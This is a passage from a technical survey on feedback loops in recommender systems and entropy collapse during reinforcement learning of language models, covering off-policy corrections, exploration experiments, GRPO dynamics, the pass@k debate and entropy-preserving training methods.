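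They then tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks for training and seven days of swaps to estimate the propensities. To compare two rankings, the engine mixed their results into one list and counted which ranking's results users clicked on more. The weighted ranking beat the unweighted one on 95 searches and lost on 60, with 102 ties. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranking, it won 87, lost 48 and tied 83. Both differences were statistically significant, but the test covered only one round of training on a small site. It doesn't show what would happen if the engine kept retraining on clicks from the new ranking.

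### YouTube's correction for old logs

YouTube has to choose from millions of videos and trains on logs from several recommenders, including older versions and others that run alongside the one it is training. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe how it corrects for this. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method, which makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, such as viewing time. It assumes that the recommendations came from the model in training. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each update by

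$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the new model recommends video $a$ to a user in state $s$, and $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the logged systems did.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of a recommender trained with and without the correction. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system recommended the worst ones most often, choosing item $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$. Without the correction, the new model learns to recommend each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old system chose it, or $i(11-i)$. It favours items 5 and 6 and recommends the best item less than 5% of the time, so its average reward is 5.5, compared with 4 for the old system. With the correction, it learns to recommend the best item and its average reward is 10.

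An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for all the later recommendations that contributed to the reward. The product of ten ratios is 1,024 if each is 2, and about 0.001 if each is 1/2. Chen and colleagues use only the ratio for the current recommendation, which adds a little bias but greatly reduces the noise. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) applies the correction over several steps.

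YouTube couldn't record $\beta$ directly, because it didn't control all the recommenders and some of them always made the same choice for a given user. Instead, Chen and colleagues trained a second output of the same neural network to predict which video the logged systems would recommend. If two systems handle similar users equally often and one always picks video A while the other always picks B, the estimate is 50% for each. This creates some overlap between systems that don't explore. However, it relies on the users being comparable, and it can't supply outcomes for videos that no system recommended.

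The team also had to account for YouTube showing several videos at once. In a second simulation, one item had a reward of 10, another had 9 and the rest had 1. The standard correction put nearly all the probability on the best item. A "top-K" version gives less credit for making an item more likely when it would probably be on the list anyway. This version split the probability roughly 60–40 between the best two items.

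According to the survey, the standard correction produced a threefold change in the recommendations compared with no correction in a live test on YouTube. This shows that the bias in the logs affected the recommendations, but not that viewers were better off with the correction. Chen and colleagues report that the top-K version gave significantly better recommendations in live experiments. Each improved version became the baseline for the next test, so adding up the separate gains doesn't give the total improvement.

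### Correcting for repeated retraining

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes CAFL, a method for recommenders that retrain every round. CAFL weights each rating using the probability that the system would recommend that item to that user, given its estimates of users' tastes at the time. The system can calculate this probability itself.

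Ordinary inverse-propensity weighting fails if a site never recommends the same item to someone twice, because the probability drops to zero after the first time. CAFL handles this by reusing the rating from the round in which the user saw the item. It requires three assumptions:

- recommending an item doesn't affect the ratings of other items or other users in the same round;
- a user's response to an item is the same in every round;
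- each item had some chance of being recommended to each user in at least one round.

The second assumption rules out recommendations that change people's tastes, although Krauth and colleagues suggest an extension for tastes that change over time. A system that always recommends its top-rated items can violate the third assumption.

In the simplest case, the system makes one recommendation per round, and there are $N$ possible pairs of a user and an item. At round $t$, a rating from round $s$ whose recommendation had probability $p$ gets a weight of

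$$W = \frac{N}{N-s}\left(t - s + \frac{N-t}{N-s+1}\cdot\frac{1}{p}\right).$$

If $N$ is 100, $s$ is 10 and $t$ is 20, a recommendation chosen at random from the remaining 91 pairs gets a weight of 100. One that the system made with a probability of 10% gets a weight of about 21, and one with a probability of 0.1% gets about 988.

Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL only in simulations, one a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation and another based on real film ratings. They compared ordinary retraining and CAFL with a benchmark that made recommendations in the usual way but learned from randomly chosen items. CAFL predicted ratings more accurately than ordinary retraining in both simulations, though usually less accurately than the benchmark.

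The results for homogenisation were mixed. In the film simulation, ordinary retraining made recommendations to different users more alike than the benchmark did, and CAFL reduced the similarity. In the version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the benchmark made them more alike than ordinary retraining did. CAFL also increased the similarity, as expected of a method that imitates learning from random data. Feedback therefore didn't cause the homogenisation in that case, and Krauth and colleagues suggest that the type of model or the amount of data can cause it. This finding weakens the best-known evidence that feedback makes users alike, because that evidence comes from a simulation of the same kind.

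In a further simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL had a mean squared error of 1.818, compared with 2.001 without correction and 1.896 for the best earlier method. But the simulated system explored far more than most sites would. It was only ten times as likely to recommend each of a user's top 100 items as each item outside the top 100, so at first almost half of its recommendations came from outside the top 100.

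### Why offline tests favour familiar models

Before a site tries a new model on users, it usually tests the model offline by hiding some of the logged feedback and checking how highly the model ranks the items people liked. If the old system mostly recommended popular items, most of the hidden items are popular too. A new model gets no credit for recommending a better but less known item, because few users had a chance to respond to that item.

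Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis measured the problem with the Yahoo and coat data in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2020). They ranked 104 models, first using ordinary feedback and then using ratings of random items. The table shows Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Offline test | Yahoo | Coats |
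|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hidden feedback | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Separate scores for rarely and often exposed items, then combined | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Rarely exposed items only | 0.72 | 0.51 |

For the coats, a $\tau$ of 0.20 means that the ordinary test ordered about 60% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

A few items can decide which model scores higher. On Yahoo, one model scored 0.270 in the ordinary test and another scored 0.266, because the first did much better on the five most exposed songs. The second was clearly better on the other 995 songs, which had 92% of the ratings, and it was also better on random songs. Jadidinejad and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, but that term normally means that the same side wins in every group and loses overall, and here each model won in one group.

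Inverse-propensity weighting wasn't significantly better than the ordinary test. The public data contain no record of what the systems showed people, so Jadidinejad and colleagues estimated propensities from the number of ratings each item had. A site with accurate logs might do better. Ignoring the most exposed items doesn't always help either. It reduced $\tau$ from 0.60 to 0.41 on Yahoo when the score counted only the top five recommendations.

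### Measuring the value of exploration

Exploration can supply feedback that reweighting can't, but it may give users worse recommendations, as Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*. An ordinary experiment tends to measure the drop in quality but miss much of the benefit from the extra feedback.

Suppose exploration reduces viewing time by 1% for the users who receive it, but the resulting data improve recommendations enough to raise everyone's viewing by 2%. If a site explores with half of its users and trains one model on all the data, viewing rises by about 1% in the exploring group and 2% in the control group. Comparing the groups suggests that exploration reduces viewing by about 1%, even though it raised viewing in both.

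*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, divides the items as well as the users, so that what the site learns from exploration can't help the control group. For example, 5% of users might see only one 5% of the catalogue, while a control group of the same size sees only a different 5%. The percentages need to match because if 5% of users had to explore the whole catalogue, each item would get only a twentieth of the feedback it would get if every user took part.

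In the exploring group, the platform reserved slots for new and little-known items and filled the rest as usual. Most of what each user sees still comes from the ordinary ranking, which limits any loss in recommendation quality. Su and colleagues found gains from these slots. They also studied how much users benefit from a larger catalogue, using a separate experiment in which the platform hid part of the catalogue from some users and compared their behaviour with that of users who could see all of it.

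Combining the two experiments requires assuming that the items exploration uncovers are worth as much as the ones the platform hid, but they may be worth more or less. Each group in the first experiment also had a much smaller catalogue than the full platform's, so a new item may have had less competition.

An earlier Google study, *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems*, added several kinds of exploration to a recommender trained by reinforcement learning. It measured accuracy, diversity, novelty and serendipity offline, then ran live experiments on a platform with billions of users. It used user conversion as a sign of long-term satisfaction and reported that exploration helped. Chen and colleagues also report evidence from YouTube's live system that exploratory data are valuable for training.

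### Which remedies have worked on live sites

Evidence from live systems is strongest for correcting old logs and for exploration, but nearly all of it comes from Google's tests of its own systems. Weighting clicks by position has also worked on a live site, though a small one. Weighting ratings has worked when tested on real people's ratings of randomly chosen items, which is better evidence than a simulation but doesn't show how users would respond to the resulting recommendations. The evidence for CAFL comes only from simulations.

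None of these live tests measured whether a remedy stops users from becoming more alike as a system retrains. A site that wants to prevent this should first compare its system with a copy trained on random data, as Krauth and colleagues did. If the copy makes users just as alike, correcting the feedback is unlikely to help.

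## Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning of language models

Entropy collapse is the early narrowing of a language model's output distribution during reinforcement learning, after which the model tries few new answers. A model that trains on its own answers gets feedback only on the answers it writes, just as a recommender gets clicks only on what it shows. If training makes some answers much more likely than others, the model will rarely try the rest in later rounds.

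### Learning from sampled answers

Developers often train language models on maths problems and programming tasks, because a program can check the results. In on-policy training, each update uses only outputs that the model has just generated itself. A round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final result is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
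3. The training program changes the model's parameters so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. It discards the answers, and the changed model writes new ones.

Methods that work this way are called policy-gradient methods. REINFORCE, which YouTube adapted for old logs, is the simplest. A common one for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with others to the same problem. If a group of $G$ answers has rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, answer $i$ gets the advantage

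$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If only one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38.

A model's entropy measures how widely it spreads probability across its options. For options with probabilities $p_i$, entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is 0 if one option is certain. Researchers usually average it over tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time.

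Two measures of success are pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%.

### How closely this resembles self-censored data

The training data are self-censored because the checker scores only answers the model writes. If none of the model's answers to a problem has succeeded, training has no success to reinforce, much as a lender has no repayments from a group it always rejects.

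Unlike a lender, a developer can get a missing outcome at any time by sampling another answer from the model. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 459 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The checker also applies the same standard in every round. The right answer to a maths problem doesn't change because a model gave it, so the model's answers have no performative effect on the scores.

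A lender that once approved a few unusual applicants still has their repayment records when it refits its model. On-policy training lacks this advantage because it discards the model's answers after one or a few updates. An answer that worked in an early round then affects later rounds only through the probability the model now gives it.

### When two answers are right

Suppose a model can give three answers to a problem. A and B are both right, as two valid proofs might be, and C is wrong. The model gives A with probability 0.6, and B and C with probability 0.2 each.

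The average reward is 0.8, so a right answer is 0.2 above average and the wrong one 0.8 below. A policy-gradient update acts on each answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. On average, the logit changes in proportion to the answer's probability times its distance from the average reward:

| Answer | Probability | Reward minus average | Expected change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
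| A (right) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| B (right) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

A gains three times as much as B because the model writes it three times as often, although the checker rates them equally. A's lead grows faster as it gets bigger. If training continues in very small steps until only 1% of the model's answers are wrong, about 90% of its answers will be A and about 9% will be B.

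Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that when an update raises one option's logit, all the others lose the same proportion of their probability. If A's logit rises by 0.1, A gains 2.4 percentage points and the other two answers each lose 6% of their probability. B is right, but because the model didn't write it this time, it loses the same proportion as the wrong answer.

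Maximising reward doesn't require B to fall further behind A. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal update, which gets the most reward for a given penalty on moving away from the current model. This update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor. If it cut wrong answers from 20% to 10%, A would rise to 67.5% and B to 22.5%, which keeps their ratio at three to one.

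The narrowing compounds because each update samples from a model that the previous update has already narrowed (*ENVS*, 2026). On-policy training is therefore a retraining loop, even though it keeps no record.

### Problems that give no signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that all eight answers in a group are wrong is $0.99^8$, or about 92%.

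| Share of answers that are right | Groups of 8 without a signal | Groups of 32 without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 90% | 43% | 3% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% |

A missing signal is harmless at the bottom of the table, where the model has little left to learn. At the top, where the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it needs an average of 13 groups of eight to get one useful group. A training run may not return to the same problem that many times. Updates on other problems also change the same parameters, and they can make the rare correct answer even less likely before the model ever produces it.

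Wang and colleagues left out training problems that their starting model solved in at most one or at least 15 of 16 attempts. This saves computing time, but it also removes the problems on which the model had the most to learn.

Entropy collapse makes silent groups more common. Eight answers drawn from a narrow distribution tend to be similar, so the checker tends to give them the same score.

### What raises and lowers entropy

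Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the change in entropy to a covariance. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) writes the result as

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a \sim p}(\ln p_a,\, \Delta z_a),$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of option $a$ and $\Delta z_a$ is the change in its logit. Entropy falls if the update mostly raises options that were already likely. In the example with A and B, the covariance is 0.047, so one update of the size in the table should lower entropy from 0.950 to about 0.903. The exact figure is 0.900.

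Training can also raise entropy. If the only right answer has a probability of 10%, rewarding it makes the distribution more even until that answer reaches 50%. Cui and colleagues found that in practice the covariance was positive for most of training, which explains why entropy kept falling. A language model that has already learned a lot of maths tends to give right answers a higher probability than wrong ones, so the rewards mostly raise probabilities that are already high.

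Wang and colleagues worked out where the dividing line lies for a single option. Raising the logit of option $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes entropy by

$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\, p_k\,(H + \ln p_k),$$

so entropy falls if $p_k$ is above $e^{-H}$ and rises if it is below. In the example $e^{-H}$ is 0.39, so rewarding A lowers entropy and rewarding B raises it. Punishing an option has the opposite effect. Punishing an unlikely wrong answer therefore lowers entropy, although it removes only a mistake.

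To test this, they trained a model while blocking some of the updates to tokens in rewarded answers. Entropy rose uncontrollably when they blocked the updates that should lower it, and fell continuously when they blocked those that should raise it.

Evidence on the covariance formula is less consistent. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared the formula's predictions with 44 changes in entropy between saved versions of models, taken from 11 training runs. The predicted direction was right in 42 cases, and the predicted size was typically off by 13%. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between covariance and entropy change. It suggests as an explanation that the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses a different optimiser. Both quantities also fluctuated a lot during training, so noise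 may have hidden a relationship that is visible over longer intervals.

### How chance narrows a model

Entropy can fall even when the rewards favour no answer over another. Huang and colleagues analyse a model that repeatedly samples its own answers and trains on all of them as if they were right. The average change from each update is zero because the samples come from the model's own distribution, but any particular batch contains slightly too many of some answers and too few of others.

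Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with 0.3, and the first probability is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.05 by chance. Entropy starts at 0.611. It drops to 0.562 if the first answer gains and rises to 0.647 if it loses, for an average of 0.605. Expected entropy has therefore fallen even though the expected probabilities haven't changed. The next batch starts from the updated probabilities. The result resembles model collapse, with the model training on its own output.

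Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls whenever entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the possible updates. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities themselves, but not necessarily in a neural network's parameters. The theorem also applies when every answer is punished equally. Entropy should then often rise slightly, because common answers are punished most often, but rare, large drops should outweigh these rises. Huang and colleagues observed such drops when they tried this.

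In real training, this random drift comes on top of the effect of the rewards. Subtracting an average reward, as GRPO does, reduces the noise, and in the experiments it slowed the loss of entropy. Runs with and without the subtraction reached similar rewards on the training problems.

Chance can also make a learner settle on an inferior action. Theorists proved this for some policy-gradient rules before anyone used them on reasoning models. Suppose a good action pays 1 and a poor one pays 0.8. The learner starts with equal probabilities and, after each try, raises the chosen action's logit by the reward it received. If it chooses the poor action first, the chance of choosing it again is 69%, rising to 83% and then 92% if it keeps choosing it. These chances approach 100% so quickly that their product doesn't shrink to zero, so from the start the learner has about a 24% chance of never choosing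 the good action.

This is the hot stove effect without a bad experience, because the poor action always received a positive reward and so was always reinforced. GRPO removes this reinforcement, since a group with identical rewards causes no update, but it doesn't remove the random drift between equally good answers.

### The link between reward and entropy

Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to their training runs:

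$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is performance on test problems, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each run. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches $b - a$ and can go no higher. On this account, the model pays for reward with entropy and stops improving when it runs out.

The experiments covered 11 models from four families. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain, according to a summary on Leon Ericsson's blog (2025). The percentages are similar because $e^H$ is nearly linear when the entropy $H$ is low.

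The ceiling applies only to runs without intervention to preserve entropy, and such interventions raised performance in Cui and colleagues' tests. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a similar curve from theory, but only under assumptions such as a particular learning-rate schedule.

A close fit also doesn't show that lower entropy causes better performance. Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy into three parts. If $\rho$ is the share of answers that are right, $H^+$ the entropy among right answers and $H^-$ the entropy among wrong ones, then

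$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^+ + (1-\rho) H^-,$$

where $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of being right or wrong, at most 0.69. In their experiments, wrong answers were usually several times as varied as right ones. A model that makes fewer mistakes therefore loses entropy even if its right answers stay as varied as before. Suppose $H^+$ is 20 and $H^-$ is 80. Raising accuracy from 30% to 60% then lowers entropy from about 63 to 45.

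The same split separates the two kinds of loss in the example with A and B. As wrong answers fell from 20% to 1%, entropy fell from 0.95 to 0.35. If A and B had kept their ratio of three to one, entropy would have fallen only to 0.61. So a little more than half of the drop came from greater accuracy, and the rest came from lost diversity.

A developer who watches only total entropy can't tell these apart. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, treats a sustained fall in entropy as a collapse only if reward has also stopped rising. This rule is sensible and practical, but it misses cases in which reward keeps rising while right answers become less varied.

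Higher entropy isn't always better. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that maths performance suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large, because a model that answers almost at random rarely produces anything worth reinforcing. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), a filter that blocked too many entropy-lowering updates caused reward to collapse after about 150 steps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that some researchers have improved models by minimising entropy.

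### A logged collapse

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (July 2026) describes a collapse in a small agent that answers questions by searching for information. The agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps.

These figures are averages per token. A model choosing between two tokens has an entropy of 0.188 if it picks the less likely one about 4.7% of the time, and 0.070 if it does so about 1.3% of the time. Over a 100-token passage, it would pick the less likely token about five times at the start of training and about once at the end.

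In Verma's account, the agent kept returning to the same search queries and first guesses. The answers in each group became alike and received similar rewards, so the updates shrank and learning stalled. Nothing crashed, and the reward looked flat but acceptable. Longer training would only have reinforced the narrower set of answers.

This evidence comes from one run of one small model, and Verma logged the start and end points but interpolated the curve between them. We also can't tell from the log whether falling entropy caused the stall, because an agent that had learned all it could from its training questions would also show falling entropy and a stall. Verma's later attempts to stop the collapse are better evidence, since they changed how entropy behaved on the same task.

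### Does training sharpen a model or extend it?

A model can gain accuracy on typical problems while losing the ability to solve rare ones. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and its average pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it solves the easy problem 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. Average pass@1 has risen to 45%, but average pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

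Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

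The base models could also solve almost every problem that the models trained with reinforcement learning solved. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning sharpened abilities the base model already had, whereas learning from a stronger model's answers could add new ones.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number despite bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 school-level maths problems that it rarely solved. The trained model had done so for 23 of 25 that it rarely solved. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass all its tests.

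Entropy collapse accounts for only part of the loss. Making the trained model's sampling more random, so that its entropy matched the base model's, improved its pass@k slightly but left it below the base model's. More randomness spreads probability over all kinds of alternatives, without favoring the right answers that training had suppressed. Increasing the group size from eight answers to 32 also helped only slightly.

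ProRL, a 2025 project, is the best-known early counterexample to the claim that training doesn't extend a model's abilities. It trained a model for much longer than usual and reported that the model could solve new problems. *AuXSpec* (2026) provides some of the clearest recent evidence that training does extend them, and reports that the gains were largest where the starting model was weak.

*AuXSpec* trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 85.7% of the problems and the trained model solved 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. With only eight attempts, the trained model solved 88.2%.

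This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found with the same kind of test. It still doesn't prove that the starting model couldn't solve the 33 problems, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Wang and colleagues also found gains on both measures. Ordinary GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school maths competition, from 11.4% to 16.9%, and its pass@32 from 36.7% to 50%. But 32 attempts may be too few for a base model to catch up with the trained one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

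*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) offers evidence that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens models. Yang compared 20 published models, including a later version of ProRL, with their starting models, all of which already wrote out long chains of reasoning. Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing an answer within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part also subtracts problems that only the starting model solved.

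If 80% of a model's finished answers are right, finishing 90% of its answers instead of 60% raises its score from 48% to 72% without any improvement in its reasoning. Yang found that under tight length limits, 82% of the change in score came from finishing more answers. On one set of problems where the trained models had gained in this way, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With a much higher limit, the starting models scored 80%.

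When the starting model already finished nearly all its answers, training mainly made it more reliable. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang drew more answers or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and the result held for just 3.5% of them.

In Yang's small training run, rewards raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had solved it at least once. The resemblance to self-censored data matters most here, because rewarding a problem's successes can make a rare success common, but something else has to make the first one likely enough to occur. Practice on easier problems might do this, since the model uses the same parameters for every problem, and that would be one way for long training to extend what a model can do.

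The results may differ because the studies used different tasks and starting models. Maths problems are common in training text, so a base model may already have most of the methods it needs. Formal specifications are probably much rarer, which leaves more for reinforcement learning to add. This explanation would also fit the ProRL result, but nobody has tested it by varying only the model's earlier exposure to a task.

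The two sides also differ on what counts as an ability. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, so any claim about what a base model "can" do depends on the number of attempts allowed. Raising a success rate from one in 1,000 to one in two counts as sharpening an existing ability if the test allows thousands of attempts, and as a new ability if it allows 100. The improvement is equally valuable to a user who asks once, whichever term is used.

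In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as debated. The evidence so far suggests that short training on familiar maths mostly sharpens abilities a model already has, and that other tasks or longer training can extend them. The crossovers Yue and colleagues measured are specific to certain training methods and models from 2025, none with more than 32 billion parameters, and they don't set a limit for current models. Yue and colleagues expected that larger-scale training, better exploration and tasks with several rounds of interaction might change the result.

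The harm from a loss of diversity depends on how people use the model. Someone who takes its first answer benefits from higher pass@1 and loses little if the model no longer produces its second-best method. But a user who samples hundreds of answers and checks them all, for instance to find a proof, may do better with a less accurate model whose answers vary more. Further training also involves sampling many answers and checking them, so a model that has lost diversity has less to learn from in the next round.

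## Methods that preserve exploration in language-model training

Developers have tried to keep a model's answers varied by changing the training update, the reward, or the problems and answers the model learns from. Any of these changes can make the answers too varied, because most alternatives to a good answer are bad.

### Entropy bonuses

The oldest remedy adds a multiple of the model's entropy to the quantity that training maximises:

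$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] + \beta H .$$

Take the earlier model that gives the right answers A and B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong answer C with probability 0.2. The bonus adds $-\beta p_i (H + \ln p_i)$ to the expected change in each logit:

| Answer | Reward alone | With $\beta = 0.3$ | With $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| B (right) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
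| C (wrong) | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.03 |

With the smaller bonus, B catches up with A while C keeps becoming less common. But the bonus raises B and C by the same amount, because it depends only on their probabilities. With the larger bonus, C becomes more common because its logit falls much less than A's. A language model may choose from more than 100,000 tokens at each step, and nearly all of them are wrong, so a strong bonus mostly encourages nonsense.

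Verma ran into this problem when trying to repair the search agent whose entropy had collapsed. A large entropy bonus made the agent uncertain about everything, and it produced incoherent noise. With a smaller bonus, accuracy peaked temporarily, but entropy still exploded, only more slowly. Verma concludes that no fixed bonus is stable, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training.

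Two failed settings can't prove that, but an adjustable bonus does seem to work better. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) measured entropy at the start of training, then doubled the bonus whenever entropy fell below that level and halved it whenever entropy rose above it. If the bonus became very small and entropy was still too high, they replaced the bonus with a penalty. With an 8-billion-parameter model, entropy ended 6% below its starting level, compared with 64% below under ordinary GRPO.

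### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Another old remedy penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. The penalty on an answer $y$ is a multiple of $d = \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, the log of how much more likely the answer has become. The average of $d$ over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Several research groups have dropped the penalty because it limits how much a model can learn.

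Huang and colleagues propose a conditional version that applies only to right answers and subtracts their average:

$$c_i = d_i - \text{mean}(d_j \text{ over the right answers in the group}).$$

Suppose training raises A from 0.6 to 0.72 and B from 0.2 to 0.24. Both have become 20% more likely, so $d$ is 0.18 for each. The ordinary penalty discourages both, although the model has only become more accurate, while the conditional penalty is zero. If A instead rises to 0.8 and B drops to 0.1, then in a group containing one of each, A gets a penalty of 0.49 and B gets a bonus of the same size.

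Huang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school maths for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. A conditional penalty preserved the variety of right answers about as well as an ordinary one, and accuracy was higher throughout. It also did better across the tests than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. With no penalty, the model was most accurate on problems similar to its training set, but its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set.

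This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model. The method also can't bring back an answer the model has stopped writing. If every right answer in a group is A, all the values of $d$ are equal and the conditional penalty is zero.

### Asymmetric clipping

To save computing time, developers often use each batch of answers for more than one update. After the first update, the model differs from the version that generated the answers. A method called clipping therefore tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio leaves the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$.

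With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2% per batch, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. DAPO, a method from 2025, raises only the upper limit, to 1.28 times the old probability, a change known as Clip-Higher. A token could then climb from 1% to 50% in about 16 batches instead of 22.

Wang and colleagues use their entropy formula to explain why raising the upper clipping limit helps. Clipping mostly affects tokens with a probability below about 15%, and rewarding an unlikely token usually raises entropy. The ordinary upper limit therefore blocks many of the updates that would keep the model's answers varied. If a developer uses each batch for only one update, however, the ratio of new to old token probabilities is always 1, and neither the upper nor the lower limit has any effect.

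In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the limits depend on a token's probability. A looser upper limit for unlikely tokens and a tighter one for likely tokens raises entropy. Varying the lower limit in the same way reduces entropy, because it lets training suppress unlikely wrong tokens. They combine the two methods into schedules, such as one that raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second.

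### Limits on particular tokens

Cui and colleagues proposed Clip-Cov along with their covariance formula. The method skips the update on a few of the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy, mainly tokens that were already likely and got a large advantage.

In Verma's search agent, Clip-Higher alone delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With Clip-Cov added and set to skip about 0.02% of tokens, entropy drifted down only slowly, from 0.73 to 0.64. Verma regards this slow decline as healthy because accuracy on simple questions was still improving. But the successful run also used a different reward, so Clip-Cov may not be the only reason it succeeded. The agent's responses also got worse later.

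Wang and colleagues calculated each token's effect on entropy and ignored tokens whose effect was far above or below the batch average. They applied this only to wrong answers, and it kept entropy from falling as low as it did under ordinary GRPO. For a model with 14 billion parameters, average accuracy on 500 held-out maths problems rose from 53.0% to 60.4%, or to 61.9% with a more precise calculation of this effect. Pass@8 rose from 84.0% to 85.6% and 86.6%, respectively. They also found gains with other model families, including versions of Llama and InternLM.

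### REPO and ADAPO

Petrenko and colleagues propose two methods that use the same kind of feedback as their adjustable bonus. REPO changes the advantage of each token. Its most practical version, REPO-R, replaces the advantage $A$ of a token with probability $p$ by

$$A' = A - \zeta\,|A| \ln p .$$

With $\zeta = 0.05$, a token with a probability of 1% gets 23% more reward when the answer is right and 23% less punishment when it is wrong. A token at 90% is almost unaffected. The program raises or lowers $\zeta$ to keep entropy near its starting level. A related version, REPO-D, is mathematically the same as an entropy bonus, but it uses only the probability of the token the model wrote, which saves a lot of memory.

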